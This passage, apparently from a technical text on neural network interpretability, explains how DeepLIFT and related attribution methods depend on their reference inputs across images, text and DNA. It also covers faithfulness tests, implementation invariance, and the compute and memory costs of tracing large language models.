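A contribution is a multiplier times a difference-from-reference, so an input that equals its reference value always gets a score of zero. This is reasonable if that value means that nothing is there. The background of an MNIST digit is all zeros, so Shrikumar and colleagues use a reference of zeros, and only the pen strokes can get nonzero scores.

In other data, zero can be a meaningful value. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, describe a network that predicts a patient's risk from measurements including blood sugar. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but with a reference of zeros it would get a score of zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the reference has to come from the same range of values as real inputs,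 so a missing feature looks the same as a real one that has the reference value.

Conversely, a constant reference can overrate features simply because their values are far from it, according to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*. Many implementations still default to zeros, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them "often pathological". The problem also affects tabular data, where Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) found in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* that the reference can significantly alter the discriminative power of scores.

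### Black, blurred and random images

For photographs, a reference of zeros is a black image. Sturmfels and colleagues tested integrated gradients on Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and found that with a black reference, the black parts of a killer whale received no score. A reference of any other single colour likewise gives no score to pixels of that colour. This happens because integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the reference, which is zero when the colours match. DeepLIFT also multiplies by this difference, so its pixel scores have the same problem.

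Using a blurred copy of the image as the reference avoids having to choose a single colour. In the appendix of the DeepLIFT paper, Kundaje Lab compared blurred and black references on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The outlines of objects stood out with the blurred reference, while the black one gave more confusing results, possibly because the network was also responding to colour.

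Sturmfels and colleagues point out that blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so a pixel in a smooth area hardly changes and tends to get a low score. A blurred reference would therefore favour edges even if the network also relied on the colour of a large, even surface, so high scores along outlines are not enough to conclude that the network mainly uses outlines.

Another candidate is the valid image farthest from the actual one, with dark pixels turned white and light pixels turned black. Every pixel then differs greatly from the reference, but the reference contains a lot of information about the actual image, so it doesn't represent missing information. Random noise contains no such information, but some pixels in the actual image will match it by chance and lose their scores.

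Another option is to use a reference on the decision boundary, where the classifier's output doesn't favor one class over another. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) takes this approach and treats the sample's projection onto the boundary as the best reference. The scores then show what puts the sample on its side of the boundary.

### References for text

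Text has no obvious equivalent of a blank image. One option is to replace the token vectors with zeros. No token normally has an all-zero vector, so the network has not learned to process one, and its output on this reference may mean little.

Another option is to average the vectors, or the activations of a hidden layer, over many texts. This gives more typical numbers, though the average may not correspond to any text a person could write. The scores then measure how a text departs from the average.

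With a paired prompt as the reference, the scores explain only the difference between the two outputs. In the earlier patching example, the Louvre sentence could serve as the reference for the Colosseum sentence. If the two prompts line up token by token, the shared words start with identical vectors, so all the input contributions go to the name of the landmark. Hidden neurons at later positions can still have contributions, because attention carries the difference forward. As with patching, the scores leave out whatever makes the model name a city in both cases.

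### Averaging over many references

If no single reference is satisfactory, one can compute the scores against several and average them. DeepSHAP does this with DeepLIFT's Rescale rule:

φᵢ(x) = (1/|D|) × Σ φᵢ(x, r)

D is a set of |D| references, the sum runs over every reference r in D, and φᵢ(x, r) is the contribution of input i against reference r. The averaged scores add up to the output on x minus the average output on the references. Each additional reference requires more computation.

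The method grew out of a theory of attribution called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as players who join a game, as in the Shapley values above. The result for a group of inputs is the output one would expect knowing only their values. Computing that expectation exactly is hard, so they introduce two simplifying assumptions:

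1. The inputs are independent, so the known inputs give no information about the missing ones.
2. The network is linear, so one can replace each missing input with its average instead of averaging the output over its possible values.

Under both assumptions, DeepLIFT approximates the SHAP values when its reference is the average input. The first version of Deep SHAP used this single reference.

The second assumption fails even for a single ReLU. If y = ReLU(x − 2), the output is 2 for an actual input of 4, 0 for a reference of 0, and 4 for a reference of 6. The contributions of x are therefore 2 and −2, which average to 0. The average reference is 3, where the output is 1, so using it alone would give x a contribution of 1.

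In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee compute scores for each reference separately and average those scores, instead of averaging the references. They show that averaging the exact Shapley values for each reference gives the Shapley values for the whole set, so there is no need to treat the network as linear when filling in missing inputs.

The independence assumption remains, and it affects how correlated inputs share credit. Suppose y = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. If x₁ is 5 and its average is 3, the method must explain a change of 2 in y. Lundberg and Lee's original definition gives each input 1, because knowing either one reveals the other. Chen and colleagues instead change one input while leaving the other alone, which gives x₁ the whole 2 and x₂ nothing. Their version is better suited to tracing, since y doesn't depend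 on x₂.

### What averaging does and doesn't fix

Chen and colleagues compared a black reference with 1,000 random training images on a CIFAR10 network that was about 76 per cent accurate. Dark pixels, which were common in the images, got little of the total score with the black reference but a large share with the random images. Two other attribution methods showed the same bias against dark pixels.

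This shows that averaging removes the blind spot for black, but the new scores could still be wrong in other ways. *Expected gradients* has a similar aim and averages integrated gradients over training images. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

Averaging can also move a blind spot instead of removing it. For a weighted sum, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value of an input is its weight times its difference from the average:

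φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

An input at its average value therefore gets a score of zero, however large its weight, because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

Using more references also can't fix the Rescale rule. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that DeepLIFT's chain rule and local approximations give biased estimates of Shapley values, and that DeepSHAP's estimates are biased too. Other references might offset an error like the one Rescale makes on min(3, 2), but the errors aren't guaranteed to cancel.

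Lundberg and Lee support Shapley values partly with a test of human intuition. They told participants about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and were jointly paid $5, an amount set by the highest score. Shapley values divide the money as $3, $2 and $0, while giving all the credit to the highest scorer would pay the first man $5. The participants' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with DeepLIFT. This is evidence about what people consider a fair division, not about how a network computes its output.

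### Choosing a group to compare with

A set of references can also make the comparison more specific. Chen and colleagues trained a network on a health survey to predict whether people would die within fifteen years, then explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex had large scores when he was compared with the general population, which included many women and younger people. When the references were other older men, his sex no longer mattered and his age mattered less, while the score for physical activity rose; he was more active than most men his age.

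To find such groups automatically, they clustered the survey participants by age and sex. They then tested the scores by replacing the highest-ranked features with their averages among older men. Scores computed against the older men did substantially better than scores computed against everyone. The test and the better scores both compare people with older men, so the result shows that the scores work for the intended question. It doesn't show that older men are a better reference for other questions.

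### References for DNA

A DNA network usually takes four numbers for each position in the sequence, one each for A, C, G and T. The number for the letter present is 1, and the others are 0. An all-zero reference has no letter at any position, which never happens in real DNA.

Shrikumar and colleagues instead used the expected frequency of each letter in their simulated sequences, which was 0.3 for A and T and 0.2 for C and G. Suppose the network's output is a weighted sum, and at one position the weights are 2 for A, 0.5 for C, 1 for G and 0 for T. With a reference of zeros, a G at that position contributes 1. With the frequencies, one has to subtract the average weight:

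0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.9

The G now contributes 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because it raises the output only slightly more than a typical letter would.

Letter frequencies don't capture which letters tend to occur side by side. A dinucleotide shuffle rearranges the sequence while keeping the number of each adjacent pair, such as CG or TA. This tends to break up longer words like GATAA while preserving the local composition, as Kundaje Lab advises. One shuffle can still contain a binding word by chance, so the lab makes several for each sequence and averages the scores. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* notes that a new random draw gives slightly different scores, and that comparing two of a network's outputs requires using the same shuffles for both.

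Studies have used different references. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, a tool for predicting binding sites in plants, uses dinucleotide shuffles. *Mechanisms underlying divergent responses of genetically distinct macrophages to IL-4* uses a uniform background of letters, and *Neural network modeling of differential binding between wild-type and mutant CTCF* uses a string of Ns, where N stands for an unknown letter.

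*DARDN* uses a network that separates binding sites that cancer cells have gained from "constitutive" sites. Its reference is the average letter frequency at each position over a random 80 per cent of the constitutive sites, so that the scores show how a gained site differs from a typical constitutive one.

The 2017 DeepLIFT paper lists how to compute a good reference from data as an open question, and Kundaje Lab's software page still describes finding optimal references as "an open problem".

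### From letter scores to binding patterns

Biologists usually look beyond the scores for one sequence to find motifs, the short patterns that a protein recognises wherever they occur. A common procedure starts with BPNet, a network that predicts protein binding along a stretch of DNA, or ChromBPNet, a related network that predicts how accessible the DNA is. DeepLIFT then scores every letter in many sequences. For BPNet models, the tangermeme library generates the references by dinucleotide shuffling.

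The program TF-MoDISco turns these scores into motifs. In *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model*, it found regions with high contributions, clustered them by the similarity of their letters and scores, and merged the clusters into motifs. The researchers then searched for further stretches that matched a motif and had a large enough total contribution. Combining many traces makes the result less dependent on noise in any one.

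*JASPAR 2026*, the latest version of a database of binding patterns, used this procedure on a large scale. Its curators trained a separate BPNet model for each of many human binding experiments, applied DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco, and obtained motifs for 240 proteins. They checked the motifs against independent laboratory evidence. This is good support for the motifs, but it doesn't show how often DeepLIFT highlights the wrong letters, because they filtered the patterns before publishing them.

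DeepLIFT can also estimate hypothetical scores, the scores each of the other three letters would have had at a position. In the weighted sum above, with the letter frequencies as the reference, they are 1.1 for A, −0.4 for C and −0.9 for T, compared with the actual score of 0.1 for G. In a deep network they are only estimates, because a different letter could change the multipliers.

*Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* used hypothetical scores to erase motifs. For each selected motif, the researchers took 1,000 sequences containing it, replaced every letter of the motif with the one whose score was closest to zero, and measured the effect with a ChromBPNet model. The choice of replacement letter depends on the reference. In the weighted sum, the letter closest to zero is G when the reference is the letter frequencies and T when the reference is zeros.

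## Do the scores pick out the neurons that matter?

Some researchers judge how faithful scores are to a network by checking whether the scores add up to the change in the output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods like DeepLIFT pass this test trivially. A more informative test is to change some of the neurons or inputs and compare the result with the change predicted from their scores.

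### Resetting a tenth of a layer

In 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues ran this test on neurons inside a network. The network classified MNIST digits and had two convolutional layers followed by a dense layer. They scored the neurons in each convolutional layer, using a black image as the reference, and then tested one layer at a time:

1. They selected the 10 per cent of neurons with the largest differences from their reference activations.
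2. They reset these neurons to their reference activations and recomputed the output.
3. They compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores.

The output was the top class's logit minus the mean logit of all the classes. If the selected neurons had a total contribution of 50 and resetting them lowered the output by 42, the error would be 8. The table gives the mean absolute errors and the runtimes:

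| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 13.7 |
| Gradient times difference-from-reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 13.8 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564.1 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,082.6 |

This table uses a version of integrated gradients for hidden neurons. As the input moves from the reference to the actual image, each neuron's activation changes. The method multiplies each small change in activation by the gradient and adds up the results. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that this equals conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues had proposed earlier that year and found hard to scale.

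The default rules, RevealCancel in the dense layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers, had the lowest error in both layers. Their error was 43 per cent lower than that of integrated gradients in the second layer, but only 8 per cent lower in the first. This may be because the second layer's activations reach the logits through only the dense layer's ReLUs, where the default is RevealCancel. The first layer's activations must also pass through the second layer's ReLUs, where the default is Rescale.

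With Rescale alone, DeepLIFT did hardly better than the gradient times the difference-from-reference, so the improvement came from RevealCancel. Captum and DeepSHAP don't offer RevealCancel, so the best result in the table doesn't apply to the version of DeepLIFT that most people can easily run. The simple gradient did well here, but Shrikumar and colleagues warn against relying on it for that reason, because it still fails when neurons saturate.

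DeepLIFT's default rules ran about 37 times faster than ten-step integrated gradients, but this figure exaggerates the difference between the methods. Shrikumar and colleagues say that their code for integrated gradients used batches inefficiently, processing the points for only one image at a time. The runtimes support this, since integrated gradients took less than twice as long with ten times as many steps.

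### What an MNIST network can show

A small network makes it practical to reset neurons and measure the real effect. It is also an easy case for DeepLIFT because it contains only weighted sums and ReLUs before its softmax, the digits have an obvious reference, and errors have few layers in which to build up. DeepLIFT's success here doesn't show that it works on larger networks, although a failure would have left little reason to expect it to.

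The test also compares only totals. Suppose resetting one neuron lowers the output by 5, resetting another lowers it by 1, and resetting both lowers it by 6. Scores of 1 and 5 would have an error of zero, even though they rank the neurons in the wrong order. Because the researchers selected neurons by their activations, the test also doesn't check whether the neurons with the highest scores have the largest effects.

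### No single score fits every group

Resetting 10 per cent of a layer is also only one possible test. Ancona and colleagues generalise it in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if the scores in every group of n inputs add up to the change in the output when that group is removed. If n is the total number of inputs, this is summation-to-delta. If n is 1, each score must equal the effect of removing that input alone.

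"Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks" proves that the scores from DeepLIFT with Rescale, integrated gradients and gradient times input can match the effect of removing any set of inputs only if the network behaves linearly. For example, take a network that computes min(i₁, i₂), with inputs (3, 2) and a reference of zeros. Removing either input lowers the output by 2, and so does removing both. To match the single removals, both scores would have to be 2, but then they would add up to 4, which is too high for removing both. The same problem arises for any two hidden neurons that interact in this way.

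Since perfect scores are impossible, Ancona and colleagues measured how well the summed scores of a group of features correlated with the change in the output when that group was removed. For each input, they drew 100 random groups of each size, from one feature up to about 80 per cent of the features. They tested networks that classified digits, photographs and film reviews. Removing one feature at a time was best at identifying the few most important features, while DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were better at predicting the effect of removing large groups.

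DeepLIFT with Rescale agreed so closely with integrated gradients that the researchers call it a good and faster approximation. The exception was a network that multiplies activations together, where DeepLIFT's scores no longer added up to the change in the output. The two methods also agreed closely in the 2018 test, with errors of 255.1 for integrated gradients and 255.5 for DeepLIFT in the second layer. But this agreement is weak evidence that either method is right, because they share some mistakes, such as giving i₁ a score of 0 in the min network.

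On Inception V3, a much larger image network, all the gradient-based methods, including DeepLIFT, were often wrong about whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. A user who wants to know which neurons raise an output and which lower it needs the sign of each score to be right.

### Erasing pixels and planting motifs

In the 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues tested scores for inputs instead of neurons. In the first experiment, they tried to turn one MNIST digit into another by erasing pixels. This can work for an 8 and a 3 because removing part of the 8 can leave something like a 3. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They then erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, starting with those that had the largest positive differences.

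The DeepLIFT paper reports how far erasing pixels according to their scores moved the network's log-odds from the original digit towards the target, using 1,000 test images. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule beat the other backward methods, including integrated gradients, and replacing it with the Rescale rule in various layers made the results worse.

Erasing a pixel meant setting it to zero, the background value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed parts, both in deletion tests, which remove features from an input, and in insertion tests, which add them back.

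The second experiment used simulated DNA, so the researchers knew where the important letters were. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. The sequences were split equally among those with both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1, and neither. They trained a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer to predict whether a sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained the GATA1 motif, and whether it contained the TAL1 motif.

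Good scores should highlight the TAL1 motif for the TAL1 question but not for the GATA1 question, and should highlight both motifs for the question about both. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, assigned importance to TAL1 motifs on the GATA1 question. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less on the question about both. The answer to that question is yes only if both motifs are present, so it resembles min(i₁, i₂).

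Using RevealCancel in the dense layer corrected these misses. Using it in the convolutional layers as well added noise, so the best version used Rescale there instead. On MNIST, the best version had used RevealCancel throughout. A user with a new network can't know in advance which combination will work better.

### Real DNA and larger networks

The results on real DNA are much less favourable. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, compared DeepLIFT with four other methods on three large pretrained DNA networks. The networks predicted where five proteins bind, and a database of binding sites gave the locations of the real motifs. The researchers also surveyed 3,575 genomics papers that used interpretability methods. They found that 86 per cent used only one, so a disagreement between methods would have gone unnoticed in most of them.

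Zhou and colleagues first compared the 20 highest-scoring positions under each method. For each pair of methods, they divided the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had the highest overlap, at 0.494, which means their lists shared about 13 of 20 positions. The researchers describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions, but that is a share of all the positions on either list. Agreement over whole sequences was weaker, with an average rank correlation below 0.4 for every pair of methods.

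They then masked letters in order of importance and measured how quickly the predicted probability fell. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive motif, one network's predicted probability fell fastest when they ranked letters by the effect of mutating each one. It fell more slowly with integrated gradients, and slowest with DeepLIFT and a method called the Categorical Jacobian.

In the same network, they also checked whether the highest-scoring stretch of each sequence overlapped the real motif:

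| Protein | Typical overlap with the real motif |
|---|---|
| CTCF | above 0.5 for all five methods |
| MAX and GATA1 | mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 |
| SP1 and TBP | close to 0 for all five methods |

GATA1 is one of the two proteins whose motifs DeepLIFT found in the simulation. The new networks are far larger than the one in the simulation, and one of them is a transformer, which uses attention, an operation DeepLIFT's original rules don't cover. The results therefore depend partly on how the software handled such operations.

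A low overlap can also result from how the network makes its predictions. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C. If a network predicts SP1 binding from the share of these letters instead of from the motif, even an accurate trace would not single out the motif. The masking test is consistent with this explanation, since removing the top-ranked letters hardly changed the predictions for SP1 and TBP under any method. But the same result could also occur if all five methods missed the letters that mattered.

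DeepLIFT does better in some comparisons on images. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the pointing game to check whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the labelled object. DeepLIFT with Rescale scored 0.727, compared with 0.635 for integrated gradients. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.789. DeepLIFT also beat integrated gradients on both measures of pixel-flipping, in which researchers replace pixels in order of their scores. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which applies comparison with a reference to a newer type of image network, reports better pixel-flipping results than an existing method on 1,000 images.

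On text, by contrast, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found that DeepLIFT was consistently one of the two worst methods on four datasets, though it took about a tenth of the computation of integrated gradients. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, note that different measures of faithfulness often give conflicting results for the same explanation.

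These benchmarks test scores for inputs, and a method that scores inputs well may not score hidden neurons well. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested other attribution methods, including integrated gradients, on internal features. The correlation between a feature's score and the size of the effect of changing it was only 0.26 to 0.28.

### Do the scores depend on the later layers?

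A trace of the label "cat" should depend on the layers that turn the network's internal features into labels, but many backward methods fail this requirement. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) replaced the weights of the later layers with random numbers and checked whether the scores changed. They tested two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 200 photographs.

Scores from guided backpropagation, Deep Taylor Decomposition and common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) barely changed. These methods also gave nearly the same scores for a randomly chosen label as for the correct one. Of the methods that Sixt and colleagues classed as modifying the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed.

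Several of the failing methods pass back only positive shares. Suppose that each layer has two neurons, and that each neuron passes two-thirds of its score to the neuron directly below and one-third to the other one. The scores for two different outputs then become more and more alike:

| Layers passed | Scores for output 1 | Scores for output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 |
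| 2 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |

After three layers, the scores hardly depend on which output the trace started from. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices generally behave this way, so the later layers change only the overall size of the scores. DeepLIFT avoids this because a negative weight can turn a positive score into a negative one and vice versa. When the researchers altered DeepLIFT to keep positive and negative scores apart, it failed too.

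This result holds for much larger networks than the MNIST one, but passing the test is only a minimum requirement. Gradient times input also depends on the later layers, but it gives both inputs of the saturated network a score of zero.

### Two networks that compute the same function

When a test goes badly, it is hard to tell whether the network or the attribution method is at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore preferred to judge methods by axioms, properties that any good method should have. One axiom, implementation invariance, is that if two networks give the same output for every input, a method should give their inputs the same scores.

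DeepLIFT violates this axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues use these two networks as an example:

Network A: y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

Network B: y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks compute the same function, because the sums inside their outer ReLUs are equal when x₁ is at least 1 and both networks output 0 when it is below 1. Both outputs rise from 0 at the all-zeros reference to 1 at (3, 1).

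In network A, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, so the outer ReLU's Rescale multiplier is 1/2. This gives x₁ a score of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and x₂ a score of −1 × 1/2 = −0.5. In network B, the corresponding sum rises from 0 to 1, so the outer ReLU's multiplier is 1. The output of the ReLU around x₁ − 1 rises by 2 while x₁ rises by 3, so that ReLU's multiplier is 2/3. This gives x₁ a score of 3 × 2/3 = 2 and x₂ a score of −1.

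| Method | x₁ in A | x₂ in A | x₁ in B | x₂ in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Integrated gradients always gives matching scores, because it uses only gradients of the function as a whole. RevealCancel gives matching scores here, but isn't guaranteed to for other networks. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the difference matters in practice because training could produce either version, depending on details such as the random starting weights.

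Their argument is about inputs, but a hidden neuron is part of the implementation. If we replace a neuron with two identical copies and halve the weights leading out of each, the network's output stays the same, but each copy should get half of the original neuron's score. Equivalent networks can have neurons that do different work, so requiring identical neuron scores would make no sense.

This reply doesn't justify every difference in scores. In networks A and B, each input feeds one inner ReLU, so that neuron has the same score as its input. Resetting the neuron fed by x₁ lowers the output by 1 in both networks, and resetting the neuron fed by x₂ raises it by 1 in both. Rescale still gives the first neuron 1.5 in A and 2 in B. That difference doesn't correspond to any difference in what happens when the neuron is reset, even if it can be said to compute different things in the two networks.

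The reply fails completely if two networks have the same neurons up to some layer and compute the same function of them afterwards. Changing those neurons then has the same effect on both outputs, so their influence can't justify different scores. Captum's two treatments of min(3, 2) are an example if the 3 and 2 come from hidden neurons.

The problem can be severe in a large network, at least for some methods. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes an experiment on VGG19 in which some regions of the input had no connection to the output being explained. The researchers inserted a linear layer that picked up signals from these regions and then cancelled them, leaving the output unchanged. A version of LRP that follows only positive contributions moved nearly all its scores to these regions. DeepLIFT's Linear rule would not make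 this mistake, because it keeps the signs of the weights, so the positive and negative contributions cancel.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) faults DeepLIFT for giving unequal scores to inputs that carry the same information. For tracing, though, unequal scores are correct if the network relies more on one of the inputs, as in the earlier example of correlated inputs.

In their 2018 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues accept that DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance. They say users may therefore sometimes prefer integrated gradients for hidden neurons, even though DeepLIFT was faster and more accurate in their own test.

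## How does the cost of tracing grow with the network?

How well a backward method scales depends on what it has to return. Scoring every neuron takes about three times as much computation as running the network once, however many neurons it has. Scoring every connection takes millions of times more, and listing every route from the input to the output is infeasible even for a small language model.

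### The work in a single trace

Most of the computation in a network goes into weighted sums. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, so it takes about 16 billion operations per token. Its 32 layers have 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in all.

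The backward pass uses every weight again to pass a score from each sum back to its inputs, which takes another 2 operations. Training takes about 2 more to work out how to adjust each weight. DeepLIFT makes two forward passes and one backward pass, so it takes about

2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per parameter per token

or three forward passes of work. A network ten times larger takes ten times as much work to trace, but it also takes ten times as much work to run. RevealCancel's second multiplier makes the trace more expensive without changing how the cost grows.

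This count leaves out attention, which compares each token with every earlier one, so its work per token grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, this work is less than 0.2 per cent of the total at 100 tokens but equals the work on the weights at about 60,000. Because attention multiplies activations by other activations, its backward pass has to compute gradients for both and takes about twice as much work as its forward pass. On very long texts, a trace therefore takes closer to four forward passes of work than three.

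Newer methods for transformers need similar amounts of compute. *Dual Path Attribution*, by Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, describes its method as taking constant time with respect to the number of components, meaning that one forward and one backward pass are enough however finely the model is divided. Each pass still takes more compute on a larger model.

Ablation scales poorly because each neuron needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token position. Ablating each one separately would mean running the model on about 2.8 trillion tokens, at 2 operations per parameter for each token. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, at about 6 operations per parameter for each token. Ablating every neuron on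 this one prompt would therefore take about two-thirds as much computation as training the model. Reusing results from the layers and positions that an ablation can't affect would reduce the ablation computation to about a quarter of that amount, or about one-sixth of the computation used in training.

The gap in compute between a backward trace and ablating every neuron widens as networks grow. Doubling the number of layers doubles both the neurons and the parameters, so a backward trace takes twice as much compute and ablating every neuron takes four times as much. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the neurons but quadruples the weights, so the trace takes four times as much compute and the ablations take eight times as much.

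### References, targets, steps and generated tokens

A DeepLIFT multiplier depends on both the reference and the target, so every combination of the two needs its own backward pass. With r references and k targets, explaining one input takes

1 + r forward passes and r × k backward passes

Tracing one input with ten references and five targets takes 11 forward passes and 50 backward passes, about twenty times the work of a single trace. If many inputs share a reference, the reference needs only one forward pass, but each input still needs its own backward pass.

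Tracing each of a language model's logits separately takes one backward pass per token in its vocabulary. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives GPT-5's vocabulary as 200,000 tokens, so this would take 200,000 passes at one position. Researchers usually trace one logit, the difference between two, or a sum instead. Arora and colleagues, for example, trace the sum of the five highest logits in one backward pass. The scores then show which neurons raised the sum, but not which favoured one logit over the others.

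Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for each step, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. At 300 steps, the top of the range Sundararajan and colleagues give, it takes about 200 times as much computation as DeepLIFT with one reference. Arora and colleagues used only 10 steps on Llama 3.1 8B, but that still required 10 backward passes, compared with one for RelP, a method that adapts the backward pass to transformers.

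Tracing takes even more computation if each component follows its own path from its reference value to its actual value. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses this version of integrated gradients for attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer. With S steps, it takes S backward passes for each head, so the computation grows with the number of components, as it does for ablation.

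Generating text multiplies the computation again, because each new token is a separate prediction with its own target. In an example from Mindful Modeler, relating every token of a six-token answer to every token of an eight-token question takes 8 × 6 = 48 scores. Estimating Shapley values takes at least a couple of hundred model calls per answer token, or well over a thousand for this answer.

Backward methods are cheaper, but their cost still grows faster than the text. Since earlier tokens don't depend on later ones, one forward pass over the finished text supplies all the activations. Each generated token then needs a backward pass over everything before it. With a prompt of P tokens and an answer of G tokens, the backward passes together cover

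G × P + G × (G − 1)/2 tokens

For a prompt of 100 tokens:

| Length of answer | Tokens processed to generate it | Tokens covered by the backward passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 1,045 | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 599,500 | about 545 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | about 51 million | about 5,000 |

Each of these traces treats the earlier part of the answer as input. A high score may therefore point to another generated token, and reaching the prompt then requires tracing that token too.

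Pass counts are only a rough guide to running time. Arora and colleagues report that their code computes gradients one at a time and leaves much of the hardware idle. A run with few passes can therefore take longer than expected from its operation count.

### Memory

When software runs only a forward pass, it can discard most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs them again, so the software has to store them. DeepLIFT needs activations from two runs, one on the input and one on the reference.

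In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP neurons alone produce 458,752 activations per token. At two bytes each, they take up about 0.9 megabytes:

| Tokens in the text | Activations from one run | Input and reference together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 GB | 0.18 GB |
| 10,000 | 9.2 GB | 18.4 GB |
| 100,000 | 92 GB | 184 GB |

The model's weights take about 16 GB at the same precision. The stored activations therefore add little on a short prompt, but on a long document they need more memory than the weights. Actual memory use is higher than these figures because the backward pass also needs values from the attention layers and the MLP gates. Using several references doesn't have to increase memory use, because the software can process them one at a time.

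Recomputation saves memory but requires more computation. The software stores only the residual stream at the start of each layer, which in Llama 3.1 8B is 4,096 numbers per token. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software recomputes that layer's activations from the stored vector, uses them and discards them. Counting only the residual stream and the MLP neurons, this reduces the storage per token from about 590,000 numbers to 145,000, or a quarter. Recomputation adds roughly one forward pass for each of the two runs, which raises the work of a DeepLIFT trace from three forward passes to five.

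### Neurons, edges and paths

Tracing the connections takes a score for every edge, and the number of edges grows much faster than the number of neurons. For Llama 3.1 8B, the counts are:

| | At one token position | Over 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 458,752 | about 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| Pairs of neurons in different layers | about 10¹¹ | about 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Paths with one neuron in every layer | about 10¹³³ | more than 10¹⁶³ |

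A network with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons has 32 × 31/2 = 496 pairs of layers, each with 14,336² pairs of neurons, which gives about 10¹¹ possible edges at one position. A neuron can affect later layers at its own position and at later positions, so over 100 positions each pair of neurons has 100 × 101/2 = 5,050 combinations of positions. Storing all these edges at two bytes per score would take about a million gigabytes.

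Computing the edges takes fewer passes than there are edges, because a backward pass can start from a hidden neuron instead of the output and score that neuron's connections from all earlier neurons at once. Every neuron after the first layer has to be a starting point, so this takes about 44 million backward passes over 100 positions. Patching the edges one at a time would take 5 × 10¹⁴ forward passes.

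These backward passes measure the total effect of one neuron on another, including effects that pass through neurons in between. If A affects C only through B, A still gets a nonzero score for its effect on C, so a diagram with edges from A to B, B to C and A to C would show the same influence twice. Arora and colleagues therefore block the gradient at the MLP layers in between, which leaves only the direct effect. In their tests, circuits built from direct effects were more faithful than circuits built from total effects.

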